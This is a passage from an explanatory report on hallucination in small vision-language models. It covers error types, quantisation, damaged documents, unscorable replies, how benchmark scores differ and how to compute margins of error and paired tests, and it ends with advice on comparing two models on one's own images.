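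They also trained models on pairs of grounded and hallucinated answers to prefer the grounded one, which reduced this kind of error. False numbers in a prompt can also cause hallucinations. In *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision–Language Models*, Rudman, Golovanevsky and colleagues asked models to describe four waterlilies in a picture of three, for example. The models often corrected the number when there were few objects, but accepted it more often as the number of objects rose. Disabling a small set of attention heads, the components that control which parts of the input a model draws on, cut these errors by at least 40%.

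### Separating size from quantisation

Many people run small VLMs in quantised form. The 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B that Erol tested needs about 4.5 GB of memory, compared with about 16 GB for the usual 16-bit version. Erol compared this 4-bit model with SmolVLM2-500M in 16-bit form and concluded that SmolVLM2-500M "fails differently, not just more often".

Part of the evidence comes from GPT-4o, which sorted 100 wrong answers and 100 wrong captions from each model by type of error. "Object blindness" means missing an obvious object, and "semantic drift" means naming the right object but getting its colour, number or action wrong.

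| Type of error | SmolVLM2, questions | Qwen, questions | SmolVLM2, captions | Qwen, captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object blindness | 19 | 15 | 41 | 16 |
| Semantic drift | 50 | 28 | 47 | 77 |
| Prior bias | 3 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong position or count | 19 | 24 | 8 | 3 |
| Other | 9 | 22 | 4 | 4 |

In captions, SmolVLM2 more often missed objects and Qwen more often described them wrongly. In answers to questions, prior bias (answering from what a scene usually contains) was more common in Qwen, the larger model. Given overall error rates of 52.2% for SmolVLM2 and 44.4% for Qwen, prior bias would account for errors on about 1.6% of all questions for SmolVLM2 and 4.9% for Qwen. This goes against the idea that small models rely more on habits learned from text, but the evidence is weak, since it rests on 3 cases against 11 and GPT-4o sorted the errors without seeing the images.

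Some of these errors aren't hallucinations either. When asked whether some boats were seaworthy, Qwen answered that the image alone wasn't enough to tell. That was sensible, but it counted as wrong because the reference answer was "yes".

SmolVLM2 tends to agree wrongly that a visible object is absent, but it doesn't fail at every kind of negation. When asked to name something absent from the images used for questions, it passed 99% of the time and Qwen passed 56%. However, this test is very lenient, because any reply that avoids the original answer passes.

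SmolVLM2 and the 4-bit Qwen differ in more than size, so Erol added two other models in a test with slightly blurred images. The test used 100 items that the first two models had both answered correctly on clean images.

| Model | Precision | Right on clean images | Right on blurred images |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLM2-500M | 16-bit | 100 | 97 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 16-bit | 81 | 77 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 16-bit | 97 | 97 |
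| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 4-bit | 100 | 97 |

Erol's comparison of the 4-bit and 16-bit versions of the 7B model gives no good evidence that quantisation harmed it. With blur, the 4-bit version fell from 100 correct answers to 97, while the 16-bit version stayed at 97. Erol reads this as a sign that quantisation makes the model more sensitive to blur. But the 4-bit version started at 100 only because Erol chose items it had already answered correctly, so its score could not rise, while the 16-bit version's could.

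Of the two 16-bit Qwen models, the 7B version got 20 more blurred images right than the 3B version, but a 16-point gap already existed on clean images. The selection also favours the 7B model, because its 4-bit copy was used to help choose the items. A larger model in the same family is probably more reliable, though this test can't show by how much. Erol calls the size and quantisation effects only directional, and the scores are accuracies, so they don't show whether a wrong answer was an invention or a refusal.

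A model, quantised or not, would be easier to use safely if its confidence were lower when its answers were less reliable. The 4-bit Qwen's confidence averaged about 99.9% and was above 90% on all 2,000 questions, although it got only 55.6% of them right. Withholding answers below 90% confidence would therefore have no effect. SmolVLM2's confidence varied more and was somewhat more informative.

### Documents with unreadable text

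Damage to a document can remove the detail a user wants. *Perceptual Hallucination in Vision–Language Models* (Hwang, Heo and colleagues, 2026) uses "perceptual hallucination" for cases where a VLM gives information as if it had seen it, although the visual evidence is missing or damaged. Its benchmark, DocHallu, has 2,671 pairs of original and damaged images across three document tasks. The pairs help show whether damage is the source of an error. If a model reads the total correctly on an intact invoice but invents one for the damaged copy, its problem is evidently with the damage rather than with invoices in general.

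Every model tested hallucinated in this way, so small models probably do too. The rates were higher for numbers than for text, which is worrying for invoices and prescriptions because a wrong digit looks as plausible as the right one.

*Seeing is Believing?* introduces a similar benchmark of identity cards, invoices and prescriptions, annotated to show which parts remain legible. In one example, damage hides the second digit of a carbohydrate figure on a food label, leaving "5", a gap and ".1g". A 7B Qwen model answered 54.1g, reading the legible characters correctly but guessing the "4".

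Character error rate, the usual score for transcription, can miss such errors. It is the number of wrong, missing or added characters divided by the length of the correct text. If a model invents an eight-letter surname on a page of 2,000 characters, the rate rises by at most 0.4 percentage points. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026), a study of historical Uruguayan documents, warns that good benchmark scores may partly reflect a model's skill at predicting ordinary modern text. On a badly faded page, the same skill can produce a fluent sentence that isn't in the document.

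Hwang and colleagues trace the hallucinations partly to the image encoder. They used activation patching, which copies internal values from one run of a model into another to see which ones change the output. Errors from the encoder were strongly linked to hallucination and could grow as the model generated text. Khayatan and colleagues attribute hallucinations more to text, but the two findings are compatible because an encoder that easily recognises a baseball bat may still turn a smudged digit into a misleading vector.

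A second language model that filtered the answers cut users' exposure to these hallucinations by 36% on average and by up to 88%. The average cut would lower a 30% rate to about 19%. A filter can also remove correct answers, so its benefit depends on how many correct answers it keeps.

### Answers that the software can't use

Very small models sometimes answer only part of a prompt or ignore the required format. *Investigating VLM Hallucination from a Cognitive Psychology Perspective* (2025; a later workshop version adds newer models) used some prompts containing two questions and scored the replies by exact keyword matching. The table shows how many replies this method could score and how many addressed every question.

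| Model | Could be scored | Addressed every question |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B | 41% | 2% |
| InternVL3.5-1B | 14% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 19% | under 0.1% |
| Ovis2-2B | 96% | 96% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 100% | 40% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 99% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 100% | 78% |

Incomplete replies are most common in models below 7 billion parameters, but size isn't the only factor. Ovis2-2B nearly always gave a full reply, while LLaVA-NeXT-7B never did.

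An unusable reply can still be a good one. In the study's example of a reply that breaks the format, the model points out a mistake in the question, since the dog in the picture is light-coloured, not black. A person would mark that as correct and helpful, but software that checks for "yes" or "no" can't score it.

Suppose two models each answer a two-part question about 100 photographs of street stalls. Model A gives 20 hallucinated answers, 40 clean ones and 40 that the software can't use. Model B gives 28 hallucinated answers and 72 clean ones.

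| Treatment of unusable answers | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| left out | 20/60 = 33% | 28% |
| counted as wrong | 60/100 = 60% | 28% |
| counted as abstentions | 20/100 = 20% | 28% |

Model A looks slightly worse than B, far worse or better, although its answers are the same in every row. In general, if u is the share of usable answers and h is the hallucination rate among them, the three rates are

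left out: h

counted as wrong: uh + (1 − u)

counted as abstentions: uh

The last two also bound the rate a person would find by reading every answer. A's rate would be 20% if all 40 of its unusable answers were clean and 60% if all were hallucinated. The gap between the bounds is 1 − u, which is 40 points for A and would be 81 points for a model like Qwen3.5-2B, with 19% of its replies scorable.

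Researchers treat unusable answers and refusals in three ways. Shah and colleagues leave unusable answers out, as Vectara does with refusals, while Tamber and colleagues count them as hallucinated. Hong and colleagues keep refusals in the total and count them as not hallucinated. Jiang and colleagues divide by valid responses only, but this made no difference in their test because all nine models gave a valid response every time.

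The choice can reverse a real ranking too. The psychology study combines its results into a reliability score, where higher is better, with an adjustable penalty for replies the software can't score. Under the strongest penalty, InternVL2.5-1B scores 14.1 and InternVL3-8B scores 25.3. Under the weakest tested, the 1B model leads 33.2 to 28.5.

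## What the scores share and when two models can be compared

Hallucination tests differ in almost every choice that goes into a score.

| Test | Image used | Reference | Judge | Denominator | Effect of declining | Better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vectara | no | the article | HHEM | summaries written | left out | lower |
| FaithJudge | no | the passage or data | language model with labelled examples | all responses | counts as hallucinated | lower |
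| AA-Omniscience | no | a short correct answer | language model | questions not answered correctly | lowers the rate | lower |
| FACTS image test | yes | a list of facts, the image, common knowledge | language model | all questions | fails | higher |
| POPE (F1) | yes | COCO's object labels | fixed rule | none, as F1 combines two rates | depends on the harness | higher |
| CHAIRs | yes | COCO's labels and human captions | fixed rule | all captions | counts as clean | lower |
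| MMHal-Bench | yes | a human answer and a list of objects | language model | all 96 answers | counts as clean | lower |
| HallusionBench | for most items | the image, or facts if there is none | language model or fixed rule | items, images or questions | wrong with an image, right without | higher |
| SycoPhantasy | yes | a character description | fixed rule | gradings the software could read | left out | lower |

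Two scores are comparable only if they match in every column and come from the same edition of the test. Gemma 3 12B has a rate of 4.4% on Vectara's current articles and averaged 41.1% when Jiang and colleagues asked it about missing details in images. Both figures can be right, but comparing the 41.1% with another model's 4.8% from Vectara would not show which model hallucinates more.

Two models' scores on the same benchmark aren't necessarily comparable, because the judge may have changed. MMHal-Bench has had at least three judges: GPT-4, GPT-4o and, in *DreamRealm*, Qwen3.8-flash.

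### How much of a gap is chance

Even two scores from the same test can differ by luck, because another set of questions would have given slightly different results. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a test's questions as a random sample of all the questions it could have included. For a rate r measured on n outputs, the standard error is

SE = √(r(1 − r)/n)

and the 95% margin of error is 1.96 times that. A rate of 34% on MMHal-Bench's 96 questions has a standard error of 4.8 points and a margin of about 9.5 points either way, so the model's rate on all such questions could plausibly be anywhere from 25% to 43%.

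For the gap between models A and B, treated as independent samples, the standard error is

√(SE_A² + SE_B²)

In Vectara's March 2026 table, Gemma 3 12B has a hallucination rate of 4.4% and Qwen3-8B has 4.8%. With over 7,500 summaries from each model, the 0.4-point gap has a standard error of about 0.34 points. Its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.3 points in Qwen's favour to 1.1 in Gemma's, so these two rates don't establish which model hallucinates less.

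Running the same questions again doesn't remove this uncertainty. Jackson and colleagues repeated AA-Omniscience ten times on a sample of models and got almost identical net scores, so they publish results from a single run. Their check covers randomness in the answers but not in the choice of questions. For a model that gets 13% of 6,000 questions right and 70% wrong, as Qwen3.5 4B did, the net score has a margin of error of about 1.8 points, which is larger than the 9B model's one-point lead.

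For the same reason, rankings are often less reliable than they look. *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (2026) reports on a competition between systems that detect VLM hallucinations. When the organisers randomly redrew the test set 25,000 times, the order of the leading systems often changed.

### Several questions about one image

The formula above assumes that every question is independent, but POPE has six questions for each of its 500 photographs. If a photo is dark or cluttered, a model may well get several of its questions wrong, so a sixth question about that photo adds less information than a first question about a new one. With m questions per photo and a correlation of ρ between results on the same photo, the standard error grows by a factor of

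√(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

A POPE accuracy of 89% on 3,000 questions has a margin of 1.1 points if ρ is 0 and 1.6 points if ρ is 0.2. If ρ is 1, the margin is 2.7 points, the same as for a test with 500 questions.

Miller measured the effect on three text benchmarks with groups of related questions. Allowing for the groups tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, from 0.44 to 1.34, but raised it only from 0.46 to 0.51 on RACE-H, another reading test. The size of the correction therefore has to be estimated from each benchmark's data. Published margins are often too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical language-model tests are 40% to 60% too small, which would make the true ones about 1.7 to 2.5 times as large.

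### Why paired tests are sharper

If two models take the same test, some items will be hard for both and others easy for both. Those items say little about which model is better. A paired test uses the difference between the models on each item, so it removes much of the noise from the choice of items. Let b be the number of items on which only model A hallucinates, c the number on which only model B does, and n the total. Then

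gap = (b − c)/n

SE of the gap = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

Suppose that Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-8B summarized the same 7,500 articles, and that 330 of Gemma's summaries and 360 of Qwen's contained hallucinations. If both models failed on 200 of those articles, Gemma alone failed on 130 and Qwen alone on 160. The standard error of the 0.4-point gap between them falls from 0.34 to 0.23 points, which is still too large for the gap to be convincing. If both had failed on 280 articles, the standard error would be 0.15 points and Gemma's lead would very likely be real. Readers can't tell from the two published rates alone which case applies.

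*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the paired approach to several models at once. This matters for leaderboards because ten models make 45 pairs, and at the usual 5% threshold, about two of those pairs would look different by chance even if all ten were equally good.

### Do smaller models hallucinate more?

Within one family, larger models often hallucinate less, though on some tasks size has little or no effect. *CDH-Bench* (2026) compares sizes of Qwen3-VL on images that contradict common sense, and *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) compares sizes of Qwen2.5-VL on blank and mismatched images. The table lists their results alongside those from earlier tests and from Lan and colleagues.

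| Task and measure | Family | Sizes | Results | Better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, hallucination rate (Vectara, 2025) | Qwen2.5 | 0.5B, 3B, 7B, 72B | 25.2%, 7.0%, 2.8%, 4.3% | lower |
| Closed-book questions, hallucination rate (AA-Omniscience) | Qwen3.5 | 4B, 9B | 80%, 82% | lower |
| Objects in photos, accuracy (POPE) | Qwen3-VL | 4B, 8B, 32B | 95%, 97%, 96% | higher |
| Altered images, mean score (HallusionBench) | Qwen3-VL | 2B, 4B, 8B | 51.4, 57.6, 61.1 | higher |
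| Images against common sense, accuracy | Qwen3-VL | 2B, 4B, 8B, 32B | 36.2%, 43.2%, 43.5%, 50.8% | higher |
| Blank or wrong images, answered anyway | Qwen2.5-VL | 7B, 32B, 72B | 45.0%, 38.6%, 28.1% | lower |

For summaries, models seem to stop improving with size at around 7 billion parameters, at least on short news stories. On closed-book questions, larger models answer more questions correctly but don't reliably guess less often. The POPE figures come from only 300 questions, which is too few to rank the three model sizes.

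Model size has a clearer effect on images that conflict with what a model has learned, but even there training can outweigh size. The Qwen3-VL scores in the table are for the versions that answer directly. The 2B version that reasons first scored 53.2% on *CDH-Bench*, higher than the 32B version that answers directly. Among the reasoning versions, the 4B and 8B models scored slightly lower than the 2B model, at 51.2% and 51.5%, and only the 32B model scored clearly higher, at 58.4%.

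The last row of the table doesn't show how differently the models handled blank and wrong images. On blank images, the share of questions that Qwen2.5-VL answered anyway fell from 73.9% at 7B to 36.5% at 72B. On wrong images similar in kind to the right ones, it fell only from 37.5% to 30.2%, and the 32B model did worst. Extra training in when to decline cut the 7B model's overall rate to 9.4%, compared with 28.1% for the 72B model without that training. A second version of the training raised the 7B model's rate to 55.0% but cut the 72B model's to 2.3%. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* trained each larger model only once, so the exact figures are uncertain, but a developer shouldn't assume that a fix for a large model will work on a small one.

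In image descriptions, the effect of model size depends on what the researcher counts. Lan and colleagues ran Qwen3-VL on AMBER, the captioning benchmark that also measures coverage.

| Qwen3-VL on AMBER | 4B | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned objects that are absent | 7.2% | 6.8% | 8.1% |
| Captions with an absent object | 35.6% | 32.8% | 26.9% |
| Labelled objects covered | 52.3% | 47.6% | 37.6% |

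The 32B model is the worst of the three by the first measure and the best by the second. Its captions cover much less of each image, so it has fewer chances to mention an object that isn't there. In conversations about images, Li, Wang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-VL hallucinated substantially more at larger sizes, while InternVL2.5 and LLaVA-1.5 stayed level or improved slightly. They suggest that the larger Qwen models describe more, but no more faithfully.

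Size also helps with some kinds of error more than others. *KnowHal* (2026) finds that larger VLMs generally resist misleading questions better, but questions requiring outside knowledge remain their weakest area at every size. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), a study of text-only coding models, finds a similar pattern. When users requested something theoretically impossible, models with up to 7 billion parameters hallucinated 84% of the time, compared with 32% for models with at least 80 billion. When users requested plausible but nonexistent items, such as made-up software packages, the rate fell only from 88% to 61%.

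*Once Correct, Still Wrong* (2026) reports that increasing model size reduced hallucination more in Arabic than in English, and more steadily in Qwen3-VL than in Gemma 3. The language difference fits the large gap that Thoresen and Smart found between small and larger models in Icelandic.

Parameter count is a reasonable guide for choosing between models in the same family, particularly below 7 billion parameters, but a poor one for choosing between families such as Gemma and Qwen. In *Benchmarking VLM Medical Hallucination across 5 Modalities* (2026), accuracy rises with size in all four families tested, yet MedGemma 27B, a model built for medicine, trails Qwen3-VL 4B.

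### Whether the benchmarks rank models alike

A benchmark that gives inconsistent results is unlikely to agree with another benchmark. In *Measuring the Measurers*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested benchmarks for consistency on 20 versions of nine open-weight VLMs. They ran each benchmark twice, then ran it again with reworded prompts, and had people check a sample of the answers. The table gives the correlations between the models' original scores and each of the other results.

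| Benchmark | Repeated | Reworded | Human evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | 0.9996 | 0.36 | 0.96 |
| AMBER captions | 0.94 | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| MMHal-Bench | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.75 |

POPE gives nearly the same scores each time it is run, but rewording its questions drastically changes how the models rank. The reworded questions were negative, which switched the right answers between yes and no. On these questions, Qwen-VL-7B answered "no" 98% of the time, and its score fell from 79% to 50%. Trouble with negation probably explains part of these changes, and newer models may cope better. POPE's high correlation with human evaluation is also less impressive than it looks, because people checked the same yes-or-no answers, not whether the model invents things in a description.

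Lan and colleagues ran the same seven models on POPE and AMBER, so the two sets of results can be compared directly. The Spearman correlation between the models' rankings on POPE accuracy and on the share of captions that mention an absent object is about −0.2. It is about 0.3 when the second ranking uses the share of mentioned objects that are absent. The correlation between these two AMBER measures is only about 0.4, although both come from the same captions. Gemma 3 12B tied for last on POPE but had the lowest share of captions with an absent object, 26.7%. Molmo-7B-D scored a point higher on POPE, but 47.0% of its captions mentioned an absent object. These correlations are very imprecise because there are only seven models and their POPE scores all lie between 94% and 98%, but they don't support using POPE as a substitute for checking captions.

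Studies of older models support this. *THRONE* (Kaul, Li and colleagues, 2024) found that better scores on existing benchmarks did not mean fewer hallucinations in free-form answers. *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) describes one reason. When the researchers asked LLaVA about objects it had just mentioned in its descriptions, it answered that about 10% of them weren't there. The model could apparently reject some of its hallucinations when asked directly, so a yes-or-no test would miss them.

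### Who runs the leaderboards

Vectara's announcement of its new leaderboard ends by offering readers HHEM and a tool that corrects hallucinations, and high hallucination rates help advertise such products. Vectara also ranks its own model, Mockingbird-2-Echo, which placed fifth in the August 2025 table with a rate of 0.9%, as judged by Vectara's own classifier. This is a conflict of interest but not evidence that the result was rigged. The test uses only about 1,000 documents, so the differences between most of the models near the top are within the margin of error.

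Companies can also use small gaps in their marketing. The article that Intel republished from Vectara emphasizes Neural-Chat's 0.2-point lead over GPT-4. On 1,000 documents, the standard error of that gap is about 0.75 points if the samples are treated as independent.

Google's conflict is more direct, because it builds Gemini and ranks it against competitors on FACTS. Google DeepMind keeps 859 of the 1,719 grounding items private, but this offers less protection when the model is Google's own, since outsiders have to trust that its model builders never see them. Hacks/Hackers credits Google with using outside data and accepting models from third parties, but calls for replication by researchers with no ties to an AI company, which would be the best safeguard of the three.

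Artificial Analysis is a benchmarking company, so its conflict of interest is less obvious. But an OpenAI model writes the questions for AA-Omniscience and another now grades the answers, which could slightly favour OpenAI's models. Jackson and colleagues publish the prompts, the formulas and some of the questions, so outsiders can check for this bias. Developers such as Alibaba and Liquid AI choose both the benchmarks and the settings when they report scores for their own models.

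Keeping the questions private also prevents outsiders from running a paired test. An operator could solve this by numbering the items and publishing each model's result on each one. Anyone could then compare two models properly without seeing the questions.

### How to compare two small VLMs

Someone choosing between two small VLMs for a task such as answering questions about photographs of street stalls can usually learn more by testing both on a few hundred of their own images than from any leaderboard.

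1. **Use the same set-up.** Run both models through the same harness, with the same prompt, image resolution and numerical precision. If the phone will run a 4-bit version, test that version. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because it changes how the model behaves. Asking each question several times and averaging the results is better. In one of Miller's examples, four answers per question halve the variance of the score.

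2. **Collect enough photographs.** Write one question for each photo, and include some about things that aren't there. If d is the share of photos on which exactly one model hallucinates and g is the smallest gap worth detecting, a paired test needs about 7.84 × d/g² photos to have an 80% chance of detecting it. With d at 8%, a 5-point gap needs about 250 photos and a 2-point gap nearly 1,600.

3. **Repeat the test without the images, and again with the wrong ones.** A model that still names the fruit is relying on what stalls usually sell. The two runs can give very different results, as Qwen2.5-VL's did. Results without an image also need reading by hand. When Lan and colleagues requested descriptions of missing images, AMBER's software found absent objects in 95.5% of Qwen3-VL-8B's captions and 5.1% of the 32B model's, and they suspect that some such extremes come from the grading.

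4. **Count correct, wrong and declined answers separately.** These three counts are enough to calculate any of the rates that leaderboards use. Unreadable answers need a fourth count.

5. **Have people check a sample.** They should not see the judge's verdict or the name of the model. *PVFH-Bench* (2026) is a good example. Its researchers drew 50 responses from each of four tasks, labelled them without seeing the automatic grades, and agreed with the judge on 95.5%. They also checked the reference labels, and about 5% of the objects listed as present were wrong. For a comparison, the sample should include every photo on which the judge passed one model and failed the other, because those cases decide the result, plus a random selection of the rest from each model.

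6. **Run a paired test on the checked results.** Suppose that on 300 photos model A gives 225 correct answers, 60 wrong ones and 15 refusals, and model B gives 235, 45 and 20. The shares of wrong answers are 20% and 15%. Treated as independent samples, the 5-point gap has a margin of about 6 points, so it could easily be luck. But if both models were wrong on 40 of the same photos, A alone was wrong on 20 and B alone on 5. The paired margin is then about 3 points, which is good evidence that B gives fewer wrong answers about photos like these.
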